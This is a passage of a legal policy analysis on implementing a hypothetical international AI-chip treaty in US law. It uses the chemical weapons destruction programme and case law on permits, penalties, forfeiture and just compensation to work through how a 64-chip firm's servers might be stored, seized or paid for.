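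State permits and emergency planning also took years. The Defense Department may not start destroying weapons at a site until it has the safeguards required by its waste and air permits, as approved by state regulators. Congress evidently expected the permits to be necessary, because an earlier version of the statute, on Justia, let the Army fund state and local permit offices. It did so even though the same section began "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", which looks like a waiver of those permits. In Alabama, builders finished the incinerator in 2001, but it did not start operating until August 2003, partly because of disputes over how to protect people nearby.

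Congress's decisions probably caused the longest delays. In 1994 it banned the transport of chemical weapons across state lines, so the Army could not send them all to a few plants. Opponents of incineration in Kentucky had more success in Congress than other groups had in court. In 1996 Congress blocked money for incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado until the Defense Department had tested alternatives. The Army finished at its other sites by January 2012, but the Colorado and Kentucky plants finished more than 11 years later, in the summer of 2023. Officials at the U.S. Department of War said the weapons at those two sites were more complex to destroy.

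Nobody can say exactly how much of the 38 years each cause accounts for, because the causes overlap. A state might withhold a permit because of a design fault, or Congress might change the technology because residents feared the smoke. But GAO told Congress in 2004 that the delays came from problems with plant safety, environmental permits, emergency planning and budgets. No court order held up the programme for as long as any one of those problems did.

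### What would delay a chip programme

Shredding chips is far easier than burning nerve agent, and the equipment already exists. The main legal problem is the waste. Circuit boards can contain lead and other toxic metals, but federal rules exempt shredded boards from hazardous-waste controls if a company recycles them and meets certain conditions. The draft agreement bans the "salvage or resale of components" without permission. If the authority interpreted this as a ban on recovering copper and gold, the boards would lose the exemption, and a shredding site might need a hazardous-waste permit. The treaty's annex should expressly allow recyclers to recover metal from shredded boards.

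Finding somewhere to put working chips is harder. If 2,000 firms each had 64 H100s, the chips alone would draw about 90 megawatts. A new hall of that size would need a grid connection, which can take years, and usually a state air permit for its backup generators. If the hall were a federal project, it would also need a NEPA study. Since 2023, agencies have had one year for a short study and two years for a full one, so even an unchallenged study could take far longer than 120 days.

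The authority can avoid much of this by renting spare racks in large data centres that already have permits and power. It could also store chips switched off in an ordinary secure warehouse, which would need little electricity, but owners would lose all use of their chips and compensation would cost more. New halls should therefore be under construction before the treaty takes effect.

The chemical statute has two provisions worth copying for those halls. It lets the government help cover states' costs of processing permits, and it lets contractors earn up to $110 million for destroying a site's weapons early. Congress should also bar states from refusing to accept chips, so that the programme does not need a separate hall in every state.

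### Waivers, ratified permits and ordinary review

Congress can remove obstacles in environmental law in advance. For barriers on the Mexican border, it lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement that he considers an obstacle to fast construction. Challengers have 60 days to sue and may raise only constitutional claims. Courts have upheld these waivers, but opponents have sued on other grounds. In 2019 a judge in California barred the government from building parts of the wall with military money, and the Supreme Court let the work continue two months later.

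The Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, repeatedly rejected permits for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas from West Virginia to Virginia. In June 2023, Congress ratified all the pipeline's federal approvals and took away the courts' power to review them. The Fourth Circuit still halted construction that July, but the Supreme Court lifted the halt just over two weeks later. Gas was flowing within about a year of the law's passage. Ratification works only once a project has a location and a design, so it could help chip halls that were already well advanced.

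Ordinary review has also become easier for the government. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit had set aside the federal approval because the environmental study did not fully examine the additional drilling and refining the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and detail of NEPA studies, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. It added that a flaw in a study does not by itself require a court to set aside the approval.

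A neighbour would therefore find it harder to stop a chip hall by arguing that officials had ignored a power station to be built elsewhere. But *Seven County* does not affect state air and waste permits. The Supreme Court also ruled almost three and a half years after the railway was approved, so a lawsuit can cause a long delay even if the government eventually wins.

Supporters of a waiver for chips can argue that a missed treaty deadline might lead China to stop complying, and that a server hall is much less dangerous than a nerve-gas incinerator. Opponents can reply that people living next to the hall would still have to put up with its noise, water use and generator fumes, without the protection that people living near other buildings have. The Johnston Atoll plant had many more faults than its designers expected, and a waiver would also remove the outside review that sometimes finds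 such faults early.

Opponents of a waiver of judicial review can also point to the stockpile's history. Lawsuits delayed the Army by weeks, so a waiver would have saved it little time. Local distrust caused much longer delays, because residents who lost in court persuaded Congress to change the programme. A broad waiver might provoke the same reaction among people living near chip halls.

A narrow exemption would meet the immediate need:

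> For 24 months after the Agreement enters into force, no person needs a zoning approval or an environmental review to store covered chips that are switched off in a building that existed on that date. This section does not waive any rule on fire safety, hazardous waste or air pollution.

The exemption lets the government put the 64-chip firm's servers in a warehouse while a permanent hall goes through ordinary review. The time limit should stop officials from using the warehouse to avoid building the hall.

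## Criminal penalties, fines and forfeiture

Some owners will hide chips or turn away the carrier, so a chip statute needs penalties. Congress could broadly copy the 1998 Act's scale of penalties, but the Act's fines for obstruction and bad records probably now conflict with the right to a jury trial. Its forfeiture rules are also meant for property that nobody may lawfully keep.

### The scale in the 1998 Act

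| Conduct | Criminal penalty | Civil penalty | Who imposes the civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly making, owning or using a chemical weapon | Any term of years, or life or death if somebody dies | Up to $100,000 per violation | A federal district court |
| Wilfully obstructing an inspection | Up to one year for a knowing violation | Up to $25,000 a day | An administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch |
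| Wilfully failing to keep records or file reports | Up to one year for a knowing violation | Up to $5,000 per violation | An administrative law judge |

These are the amounts that the U.S. Congress enacted in 1998, and agencies have since raised the fines for inflation.

A chip statute should set its daily fine per chip, because a flat fine would be too small for large owners and too large for small ones. At the rental price in Wing VC's example, $3.25 per chip per hour, a data centre with 10,000 chips earns $780,000 a day and could treat a $25,000 daily fine as a 3 percent business cost. The 64-chip firm earns about $5,000 a day, so the same fine would soon ruin it.

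### Error, concealment and prohibited use

Chips are lawful goods with many owners, and honest mistakes will be common. A company with ten H200s might think it is below a limit of 16 chips when their memory puts it over. Under the 1998 Act, a company can be fined for obstruction or bad records only if its failure was wilful. In setting the amount, the judge considers how culpable the company was, its ability to pay and any compliance programme. A chip statute could also impose small penalties for honest mistakes, to give owners a reason to count carefully, but only after giving them a chance to correct the error.

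Prison should require more. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, and he said he did not know it could. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, because many Americans own guns innocently. The same reasoning applies more strongly to servers. A chip statute could separate three kinds of conduct:

| Conduct | What the government must prove | Suggested maximum |
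|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late declaration | The mistake, and the owner's failure to correct it within 14 days of a notice | The daily charge per chip |
| Concealment | The owner knew of the duty and hid, moved or split up chips to avoid it | Five years in prison and a fine equal to the chips' value |
| Prohibited training | The person knew the run was over the limit, or deliberately avoided finding out | 20 years in prison, as for export-control crimes |

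A technician who connects cables on a manager's instructions would then commit no crime unless he knew what the cables were for. Defining offences precisely would also avoid the problems that broad wording caused in *Bond*.

### Why the Act's fines may no longer be safe

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil "Suits at common law". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used an in-house process to fine a fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury, mainly because a civil penalty is meant to punish.

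The Court set a limit in June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the process 8–1 because the companies did not have to pay until the government proved its case in a new trial, with a jury if they wanted one. The 1998 Act gives owners much less protection than this.

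| | FCC penalties | The 1998 Act's administrative fines |
|---|---|---|
| Jury trial before payment | Available | None |
| If the person does nothing | No duty to pay | The order becomes final if nobody asks for a hearing within 15 days |
| Interest on an unpaid fine | None | Charged once the time for appeal has passed or the appeal has failed |
| Deduction from money the government owes the person | Not allowed | Allowed |
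| Suit to collect | The government proves everything again | The court may not review the order |

The government's best defence of the 1998 Act would be *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to impose its own fines for unsafe workplaces. The Court distinguished that case in *Jarkesy* because, as the Federalist Society summarises the reasoning, fraud has close equivalents in older common law and the workplace rules were new. A duty to declare chips is also new, but Congress should not rely on *Atlas Roofing* for a new programme. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication* says the majority "seems to bury the precedent" even while distinguishing it. The $100,000 penalty for chemical weapons is safer because the Attorney General has to seek it in a district court.

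The daily charges for late declarations would need the same protection, whatever the statute calls them, because they are meant to deter. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists fixes Congress could make, including providing a full new trial, charging no interest, and barring use of the unpaid order against the person in other matters. It also suggests letting people choose between the agency and a court. A small owner facing a $4,200 charge might well prefer a quick agency hearing.

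The FCC's process has a weakness that Congress should not copy. The Justice Department has five years to sue and need not sue at all, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) warns companies that a trial "may take years to materialize, if at all". For chips, a clause could read:

> The national authority may propose a civil penalty after giving the person notice and 30 days to reply. The person does not have to pay until a district court orders payment after a new trial on the facts and the law, in which either side may demand a jury. The person may instead choose a final hearing before the authority. Until there is a decision in court or at that hearing, the penalty earns no interest, and no agency may deduct it from other payments or refuse a permit because of it. The authority may sue in its own name, but it must do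 so within 180 days or the proposal lapses.

A slow penalty case need not delay consolidation, because the government can separately ask a judge to order the firm to release its servers. Courts issue such orders under their equity powers, so there is normally no jury. A firm that defies the order is in contempt of court.

### Forfeiture without a conviction

In rem forfeiture is a civil action against property itself, so the government can win it without convicting or even charging the owner. For example, the Department of Justice's *United States' Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2026), filed in January, names two shipping containers and their contents as defendants. The containers held mobile classrooms allegedly built with American technology to train Chinese military aircrews.

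Most federal cases follow the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. When an agency begins the process itself, the steps are:

1. Agents seize the property, usually with a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause.
2. The agency writes to the known owners and lenders, normally within 60 days.
3. Anyone with an interest may file a sworn claim. The deadline must be at least 35 days after the agency mails its letter.
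4. If somebody claims, prosecutors have 90 days to file a complaint in court, seek forfeiture in a criminal case, or return the property.
5. The government must prove that the property is forfeitable by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. If it says someone used the property to commit a crime, it must prove a substantial connection.
6. An owner who did not know of the crime, or who did everything reasonable to stop it after finding out, can keep their interest. The owner has to prove this.
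7. If the government wins, it takes title and may keep, sell or destroy the property.

The 64 chips would mostly fall outside this timetable. Agencies can generally use their own process only for goods worth up to $500,000. Above that, prosecutors start by filing the complaint, so the 90-day deadline, which runs from a claim to the agency, never applies. One alleged smuggler paid about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. At that price, the firm's eight servers would cost about $2.25 million. A chip statute should require a complaint within 90 days of seizure, whatever the chips are worth.

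The burden of proof depends on which law the government uses to seek forfeiture. The complaint against the containers relies partly on customs law and on an older law about illegal exports, and Congress exempted both from the 2000 Act. Under customs procedure, once the government shows probable cause, the claimant has to prove that the property is not forfeitable. Congress should state that the 2000 Act governs every chip case.

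### Forfeiture after a conviction

Under section 229B of the 1998 Act, by contrast, prosecutors must first prove someone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the judge then orders forfeiture as part of the sentence. Anyone else with an interest in the property, such as a lender, normally has to wait until after the conviction to petition for it. If the property has disappeared, the court can take other property of equal value from the offender, which would be useful against a firm that had already shipped its chips abroad.

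Three parts of the section would be dangerous to copy. First, it covers "any property" that a person involved in the offence owned, possessed or used. Read literally, that includes the 64-chip firm's whole business and its landlord's hall. Second, it makes owners of seized property pay for storage and destruction, with no exception for innocent owners. Third, it allows a defence that the property had a permitted purpose. This defence makes sense for chemicals, but a firm that hid its servers could use it by showing that it ran only lawful models on them.

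### Seizures of smuggled chips

American prosecutors already bring chip cases under export law. In November 2025, they charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 older A100 chips allegedly reached China, but agents disrupted two later shipments. Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

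In a larger investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, U.S. authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* also reports that workers for another defendant allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Inspectors would detect this relabeling when they read the chips' electronic identities before destruction.

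Agents can seize chips only if they arrive in time. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a California businessman, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). They allege that the servers reached buyers in China. A chip treaty would also need a new ground for forfeiture, because these cases depend on illegal exports, and a firm that hides its chips in an American warehouse has not exported them.

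### When taking the chips is too much

The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, including forfeitures that are at least partly punishment. The most relevant case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt. The government sought to forfeit all of it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that forfeiting the full amount would be grossly disproportional to a reporting offence for which the sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of at most $5,000.

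The amount at stake in Bajakajian's case was about 71 times the $5,000 maximum fine. If a government took $2 million worth of a firm's chips over one missed report with the same maximum fine, the forfeiture would be 400 times the fine, and the firm would probably win a challenge to it.

*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) shows that a much smaller ratio can also be too high. Indiana had taken a Land Rover worth about $42,000 from Timbs, who had sold a small amount of heroin, an offense with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Supreme Court held that the ban on excessive fines binds the states as well as the federal government, and sent the case back to Indiana's courts, which eventually found the forfeiture excessive. Timbs recovered the car in 2020, seven years after police seized it.

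Congress can strengthen its position by treating concealment as a serious offence in itself, as it did for smuggled cash in 2001. The suggested maximum fine for concealment, equal to the chips' value, would help for the same reason. But the statute in *Bajakajian* allowed a fine of $250,000, and the majority gave more weight to the sentencing guidelines. Congress should therefore also tell the Sentencing Commission, which writes them, to issue a matching guideline for chips.

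### Hidden chips and an innocent lender

Suppose the 64-chip firm owes its lender $1.2 million. The firm tells the authority that it has sold its servers, then moves them to a rented warehouse. The lender's report lists 64 serial numbers that no owner has declared, so investigators find and seize the servers.

The firm has a weak case because it knowingly lied. The lender has a good case, but only because of the 2000 Act. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect a woman's share in a car that her husband used with a prostitute. The Act treats a recorded loan security as an ownership interest, and the lender's own accurate report would be strong evidence of innocence. But once the authority tells the lender about the mismatch, the lender must cooperate or risk losing its defence.

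Two provisions of the 2000 Act could still leave the lender with nothing. The innocent-owner defence does not cover contraband or other property that is illegal to possess, so a statute that banned possession of undeclared chips would defeat the lender's claim. A court can also give the property to the government and order it to compensate the innocent party, but compensation is due only after the property has been turned into cash, which would never happen if the government stored or shredded the chips.

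The statute should instead require the government to pay the lender its $1.2 million soon after the forfeiture order and then take over the lender's right to collect the debt from the firm. Otherwise, forfeiture would wipe out $1.2 million of the firm's debt, so losing $2 million in chips would cost it only $800,000. A firm that had borrowed almost the full value of its chips would lose almost nothing by hiding them.

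### The case against civil forfeiture

Civil forfeiture lets the government take property from people it has never convicted, on weaker evidence than a conviction requires. Many owners do not contest it because a lawyer would cost more than the property is worth. Federal law enforcement keeps much of the proceeds, which gives agencies a reason to pursue valuable property over dangerous property.

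Forfeiture can also be slow. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), Alabama police had seized two women's cars after other people were caught with drugs in them. Both women recovered their cars as innocent owners, but it took more than a year. They argued that they should have had an early hearing on whether police could keep the cars in the meantime. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result but questioned whether modern civil forfeiture is compatible with due process.

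Supporters reply that some owners are impossible to convict. A shell company may have dissolved, or its director may have fled. Without civil forfeiture, the government might have to store such chips indefinitely for an owner who would never appear. This is a good argument for a narrow power. In ordinary cases, the government can already take hidden chips into storage under a removal order, so waiting for a criminal trial would not leave them in dangerous hands. Congress could write:

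> A court may order the forfeiture of a covered chip only if its owner knowingly concealed it or knowingly used it for prohibited training. The owner must first be convicted, unless the owner has died, dissolved or fled, or cannot be found. In those cases, the government must prove the conduct by clear and convincing evidence. Anyone whose chips the government seizes may have a hearing within 14 days on whether the government may keep them until trial. An undeclared chip is not contraband. Within 60 days of a forfeiture order, the United States shall pay an innocent secured lender the debt or the chip's value on the day of seizure, whichever is less, and may recover that sum from the owner. Any proceeds go to the general fund of the Treasury.

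Owners get the early hearing that the Court declined to require in *Culley*, and sending the proceeds to the Treasury removes the agencies' financial motive to seize chips. The clause does not fully satisfy opponents, because an owner who fled for some other reason could still lose chips without a conviction. Congress could give that owner, say, three years to return, stand trial and reclaim the chips' value if acquitted.

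## Paying owners so that courts do not stop the programme

Most chip owners will break no rule, so the government cannot use forfeiture against them. If it takes their chips, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation". That will be expensive, but it also protects the timetable, because courts will generally not stop the government from taking property if the owners can sue for compensation later.

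Owners can bring that suit under the Tucker Act of 1887. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington that hears cases without a jury.

### Why a right to payment prevents an injunction

American courts once ordered the government to return property it had taken, because owners usually had no way to sue for the full value of what they had lost. In the 1870s, state courts began letting owners sue for compensation instead, according to the history in the Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019).

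The *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974) applied the modern rule to a whole industry. Congress had passed a law to combine bankrupt railways into a new company, Conrail. The largest, Penn Central, had lost about $851 million since mid-1970 but had to keep its trains running until the plan was ready. Its creditors said that these losses were reducing the value of their collateral and that Conrail shares might not repay them. A lower court blocked parts of the law because Congress had capped the spending and had not mentioned the Tucker Act.

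The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a statute that does not mention the Tucker Act leaves it in place unless Congress clearly meant to withdraw it. When the government takes property, the owner must have a "reasonable, certain and adequate provision for obtaining compensation", but the payment itself can come later. Conrail started running trains in April 1976. The dispute over price lasted more than four years longer, until the government agreed to pay Penn Central about $2.1 billion.

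The Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is closer to a treaty case. To free American hostages, President Jimmy Carter had agreed with Iran to cancel court orders that held Iranian assets for American creditors, and to send the creditors' claims to an international tribunal. The Court upheld the arrangement and held that cancelling the orders was not a taking. It did not decide whether suspending the claims was a taking, but creditors could still raise that question in the Court of Claims, the predecessor of today's Court of Federal Claims.

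They could do so only because the government conceded that a federal limit on the court's jurisdiction did not apply, and the justices agreed. The statute, quoted in a case note on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, generally bars the court from hearing claims that grow out of a treaty. A chip statute should state expressly that this bar does not apply to owners' claims. If it did apply, owners would have nowhere to seek compensation, and the government would lose its main defence against injunctions.

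In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker tried to stop the EPA from using the company's secret test data to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court refused an injunction because the company could seek compensation. The pesticide law sent some of these disputes to arbitration first, and the Court confirmed in *Knick* that Congress may require such a step. A chip statute could therefore make owners apply to the national authority for compensation before they sue.

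In *Knick*, a Pennsylvania township had ordered a landowner to let the public visit graves on her property. The Court held, five to four, that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying. Courts normally stop constitutional violations, but the majority said that as long as owners could sue for compensation, courts would still not issue injunctions against takings or set aside federal agency actions for taking property without paying.

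Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but called the government's "sue me" approach "untenable". In his view, the government has no power to take property unless it pays before or at the time of the taking. No other justice joined his opinion, but paying early would satisfy even this objection.

### Objections that money does not answer

The rule protects the government only from claims that it has not paid. A judge can still stop officials from removing the 64-chip firm's servers if the firm argues that they have no legal power to do so. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the seizure 55 days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no law authorized it. A court could similarly stop an official from taking chips from a cluster below the treaty's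 limit.

Compensation may also be uncertain in such a case. According to a footnote in the railway ruling, owners cannot recover in the Court of Claims for an unauthorized taking. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), however, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic ban on evictions even though the health agency had exceeded its powers. The court reasoned that officials had acted in good faith within their general duties.

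A taking must also serve a public purpose. Courts interpret this broadly, and in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court let a city take homes for private redevelopment. Preventing a catastrophe would easily qualify. The firm would have a better argument if officials used the treaty as a pretext to give its chips to a favoured competitor.

Payment also cannot replace due process. If officials refused the firm the hearing that the statute promised, a judge could order one and pause the removal until it took place. Environmental claims against a storage site would also continue, because the neighbours who bring them are not seeking compensation for chips.

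Congress should be careful about charging owners for storing their chips. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a law made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices said the company could ask for an injunction, because making it pay and then sue the government for the same money would be pointless. Owners could make the same argument against a storage fee.

### The 2025 rulings on grants

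In 2025 the Supreme Court directed more disputes about money to the Court of Federal Claims. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), it let the government stop paying education grants while the case continued, because the claims looked like demands for payment under a contract. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* that August, it split a single dispute between the two kinds of court. The Regulatory Review's *Misframing the Trump-Era Appropriations Battles* (2026) explains that challenges to an agency's policies now go to district courts, while demands for continued payment go to the Court of Federal Claims. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett favoured that division, according to the law firm Blank Rome. The other eight justices each wanted one court to hear the whole case.

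Notice & Comment points out that the Court of Federal Claims can award damages but cannot grant preliminary relief to keep grant money flowing, so the choice of court affects delay. The 64-chip firm could therefore go to a district court to challenge the rule that defines covered clusters, but would claim the price of its chips in the Court of Federal Claims. Government lawyers might argue that a suit to block removal is also about money and so belongs there too. That argument would probably fail, because the firm's rights do not come from a contract with the government.

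It is still unsettled which court should hear some of these claims. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review *Trump v. Thakur*, which leaves some free-speech claims over cancelled grants in district court (Legal 500, *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review*, 2026). An AI company could use that decision if it said officials had targeted it for its opinions. The government has also asked the justices to let it cancel $16 billion in climate grants (ABC News, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*, 2026). One question in that case is which court should hear the recipients' claims. The justices had not decided by December 3 whether to take the case (Johansson, *EPA climate grants*, 2026).

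Drafters of chip laws should not rely on these rulings to keep owners out of district court. Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) notes that the Court of Federal Claims may be unable to repair the harm to states that lose grants. If chip owners could show that it was unable to repair their harm too, they would have a good reason to ask for an injunction.

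Under section 1500 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the owner has a suit based on the same facts pending in another court. MSLaw expects that grant recipients will have to withdraw their district court claims first. The 64-chip firm might have to choose between contesting the removal and seeking compensation. This restriction makes compensation less certain, so Congress should lift it.

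### Reading section 103 of the 1998 Act

Section 103 of the U.S. law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets owners claim compensation for property taken under the treaty. The Court of Federal Claims hears these claims, and district courts may also hear those worth up to $10,000. Scher and colleagues put the cost of one H100 at about $31,250 in 2025, so nearly every chip claim would be too large for a district court.

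Congress should copy two parts of Section 103 almost unchanged. The first covers takings by international inspectors as well as American officials, so the government cannot avoid paying by saying that an inspector works for someone else. The second waives sovereign immunity, the government's usual protection from lawsuits, including for torts (wrongful acts such as negligence), which district courts hear. If an official carelessly dropped a firm's server, the firm could claim for the damage.

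The public-purpose sentence treats anything done "under the color of" the Act or the treaty as an American action for a public purpose. It applies only to compensation claims, where it helps owners. If an inspector stole a secret formula, for example, the government could not refuse to pay on the ground that the theft served no public purpose. A chip statute should also limit the sentence to compensation claims, because judges decide what the Constitution means and would resist an attempt to stop owners from disputing the purpose.

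An owner must also give one year's notice before suing in the Court of Federal Claims. The State Department uses the year to seek redress abroad, and the court suspends any claim filed early. The wait makes sense if a foreign inspector has leaked a firm's secret, but much less if an American carrier has collected its servers, since there is nobody abroad to pursue. Interest would compensate the firm for late payment, but it might go bankrupt first. The requirement is probably constitutional, given what the Supreme Court said in *Knick* about preliminary steps, but the firm would cite it as proof that its remedy was inadequate. Sixty days' notice would be enough for claims over physical property.

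The burden-of-proof clause would be the worst one to copy. It requires the owner in "any civil action" over a taking to show first that an international official or inspector wrongly disclosed or took confidential information. Read literally, this would defeat the 64-chip firm's claim, because the firm lost its servers but no confidential information. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, but the clause would still give the firm its best argument for an injunction.

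The clause favours owners in trade secret claims. Once an owner has produced enough evidence to win if nobody answers it, the government has to disprove the claim. It is difficult to prove that no inspector leaked anything, and an AI company might value a stolen model at billions of dollars. Article IV of the draft agreement requires a log of the technical body's access to training data, which is a partial solution. Congress could require a similar log for every inspection and shift the burden of proof to the government only if the log was missing or showed improper access.

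Finally, section 103 makes it American policy to recover the cost of foreigners' wrongdoing. The Attorney General may sue a foreign country that refuses to reimburse the United States for what that country's inspector did. This does not help pay for chips that the United States itself decides to take.

### Three ways to write the payment clause

| Clause | When owners receive money | Protection against injunctions | Main weakness |
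|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, with the Tucker Act as the fallback | After a settlement or judgment, possibly years later | Good | A small owner may fail first |
| A fixed schedule of prices | Within weeks | Good if owners can sue for more, poor if the prices are final | Prices soon become outdated |
| Prompt deposit with later adjustment | Within weeks | Best | The government needs the money at the start |

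The simplest choice is for the law not to mention compensation, and the railway ruling shows that this works. But the 64-chip firm would then have no servers, income or compensation while it paid for a lawsuit.

A schedule could, for example, offer one price for every H100 bought in the same year, but Congress cannot make that price final. Congress once ordered that the price paid for a private lock and dam exclude the value of the right to collect tolls. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court held that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. A schedule would therefore be an opening offer, which many owners might accept to avoid legal costs.

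Under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, the government can take land by filing a declaration in court and depositing its estimate of the value. It gets title immediately, and the court can release the money to the owner before the trial on the final price. The government pays interest only on any shortfall in the deposit. If the estimate was too high, the owner must return the difference.

That Act does not cover chips, but Congress has used a similar method for goods. Under a 1941 law on requisitioning military supplies, an owner who rejected the government's price received half of it and could sue for the rest. A small firm with a loan needs more than half, so a chip statute should deposit the full estimate:

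> When the national authority buys covered chips, or keeps them switched off for more than 90 days after removing them, it shall within 14 days deposit its estimate of just compensation with the Court of Federal Claims. The court shall release undisputed shares to owners and secured lenders within 30 days. Anyone who accepts a payment may still sue for more, with interest. The court shall ignore any change in the chips' value that the Agreement or this Act caused. A dispute about the amount shall not delay removal. Sections 1500 and 1502 of title 28, United States Code, do not bar these claims. An appropriation for deposits does not limit what the United States owes. If the final award exceeds the deposit by more than 20 percent, the United States shall also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs.

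Section 1502 is the treaty exception from *Dames & Moore*. The clause does not require the government to buy chips that it moves to a monitored data centre where their owner can still use them. Those owners may still have a claim, but they would have lost much less.

### What the 64 chips are worth

The firm paid $2 million for its chips at the 2025 price. Suppose they would have sold for $1.4 million just before governments announced the treaty, and for $600,000 afterwards, because few buyers wanted chips they might have to hand over. The firm owes its lender $1.2 million. The resale prices are invented, but they show how much compensation depends on which measure of value the law uses.

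| Measure | Award | Lender receives | Firm receives | Debt left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $2 million | $1.2 million | $800,000 | None |
| Market value before the announcement | $1.4 million | $1.2 million | $200,000 | None |
| Market value after the announcement | $600,000 | $600,000 | Nothing | $600,000 |
| Value before the announcement plus a year's lost income | $2.2 million | $1.2 million | $1 million | None |

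Courts normally award market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. The purchase price is easy to prove, but paying it would overcompensate owners for chips that have lost value with age.

The most expensive dispute would be about the treaty's effect on the value of the chips. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court held that landowners could not claim a rise in value caused by the project for which the government was taking their land. Courts generally also disregard a fall in value caused by the project. The firm would therefore argue that it should receive $1.4 million, less ordinary depreciation between the announcement and the removal.

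The government could reply that the price fell because of general limits on AI training, which apply to every owner. It could cite *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), in which the Supreme Court set compensation for pepper requisitioned by the Army during the Second World War at the legal maximum price, although the owner said it was worth more. The deposit clause settles this argument in the firm's favour. The clause would also stop owners from profiting if a halt in chip production pushed prices up.

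Lost income is harder to recover. If the firm's chips could earn $1.8 million in a year, and power, rent and idle time would cost $1 million of that, the lost income is $800,000. But a chip's price already reflects what buyers expect it to earn, so an owner who received both its full value and its future income would be paid twice for some of the same earnings. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court refused compensation for a canning business that closed after the Army took the land where it grew its corn.

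If the government stored the firm's chips and later returned them, the taking would be temporary, and the firm could claim for lost customers as well as rent. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that a laundry company in Omaha could claim for both after the Army took over its plant for more than three years during the Second World War. The government could reduce the compensation it owed by giving the firm computing time in a monitored data centre so that it kept its customers.

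### Dividing the award

The lender has its own claim to the money. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had unpaid claims on boat hulls that a shipbuilder was making for the Navy. When the government took the hulls, the suppliers could no longer enforce those claims, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate them.

In the chip case, the court would value the servers once and then divide the money. The lender would be paid first, because the chips secure its $1.2 million loan. If the court values the servers at $1.4 million, the lender is repaid in full and the firm keeps $200,000. If the court values them at $600,000, the lender receives all of the money, and the firm loses its servers and still owes $600,000. Congress could cancel the remaining debt, but the lender would then have its own claim against the government.

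The court should release the lender's share quickly even if the firm disputes the total, since neither benefits from interest building up on an unpaid loan. If the lender and the firm disagree about the debt, the court can hold back only the disputed part.

### The argument for paying nothing

The best recent precedent for refusing to pay involves bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. In December 2018 the US government classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them, without compensation. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected the owners' takings claim. Congress had already banned private possession of most machine guns and had authorized an agency to interpret the ban. The court reasoned that the owners' title had always been subject to that agency's power to interpret the ban, so the government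 had taken nothing they were entitled to keep.

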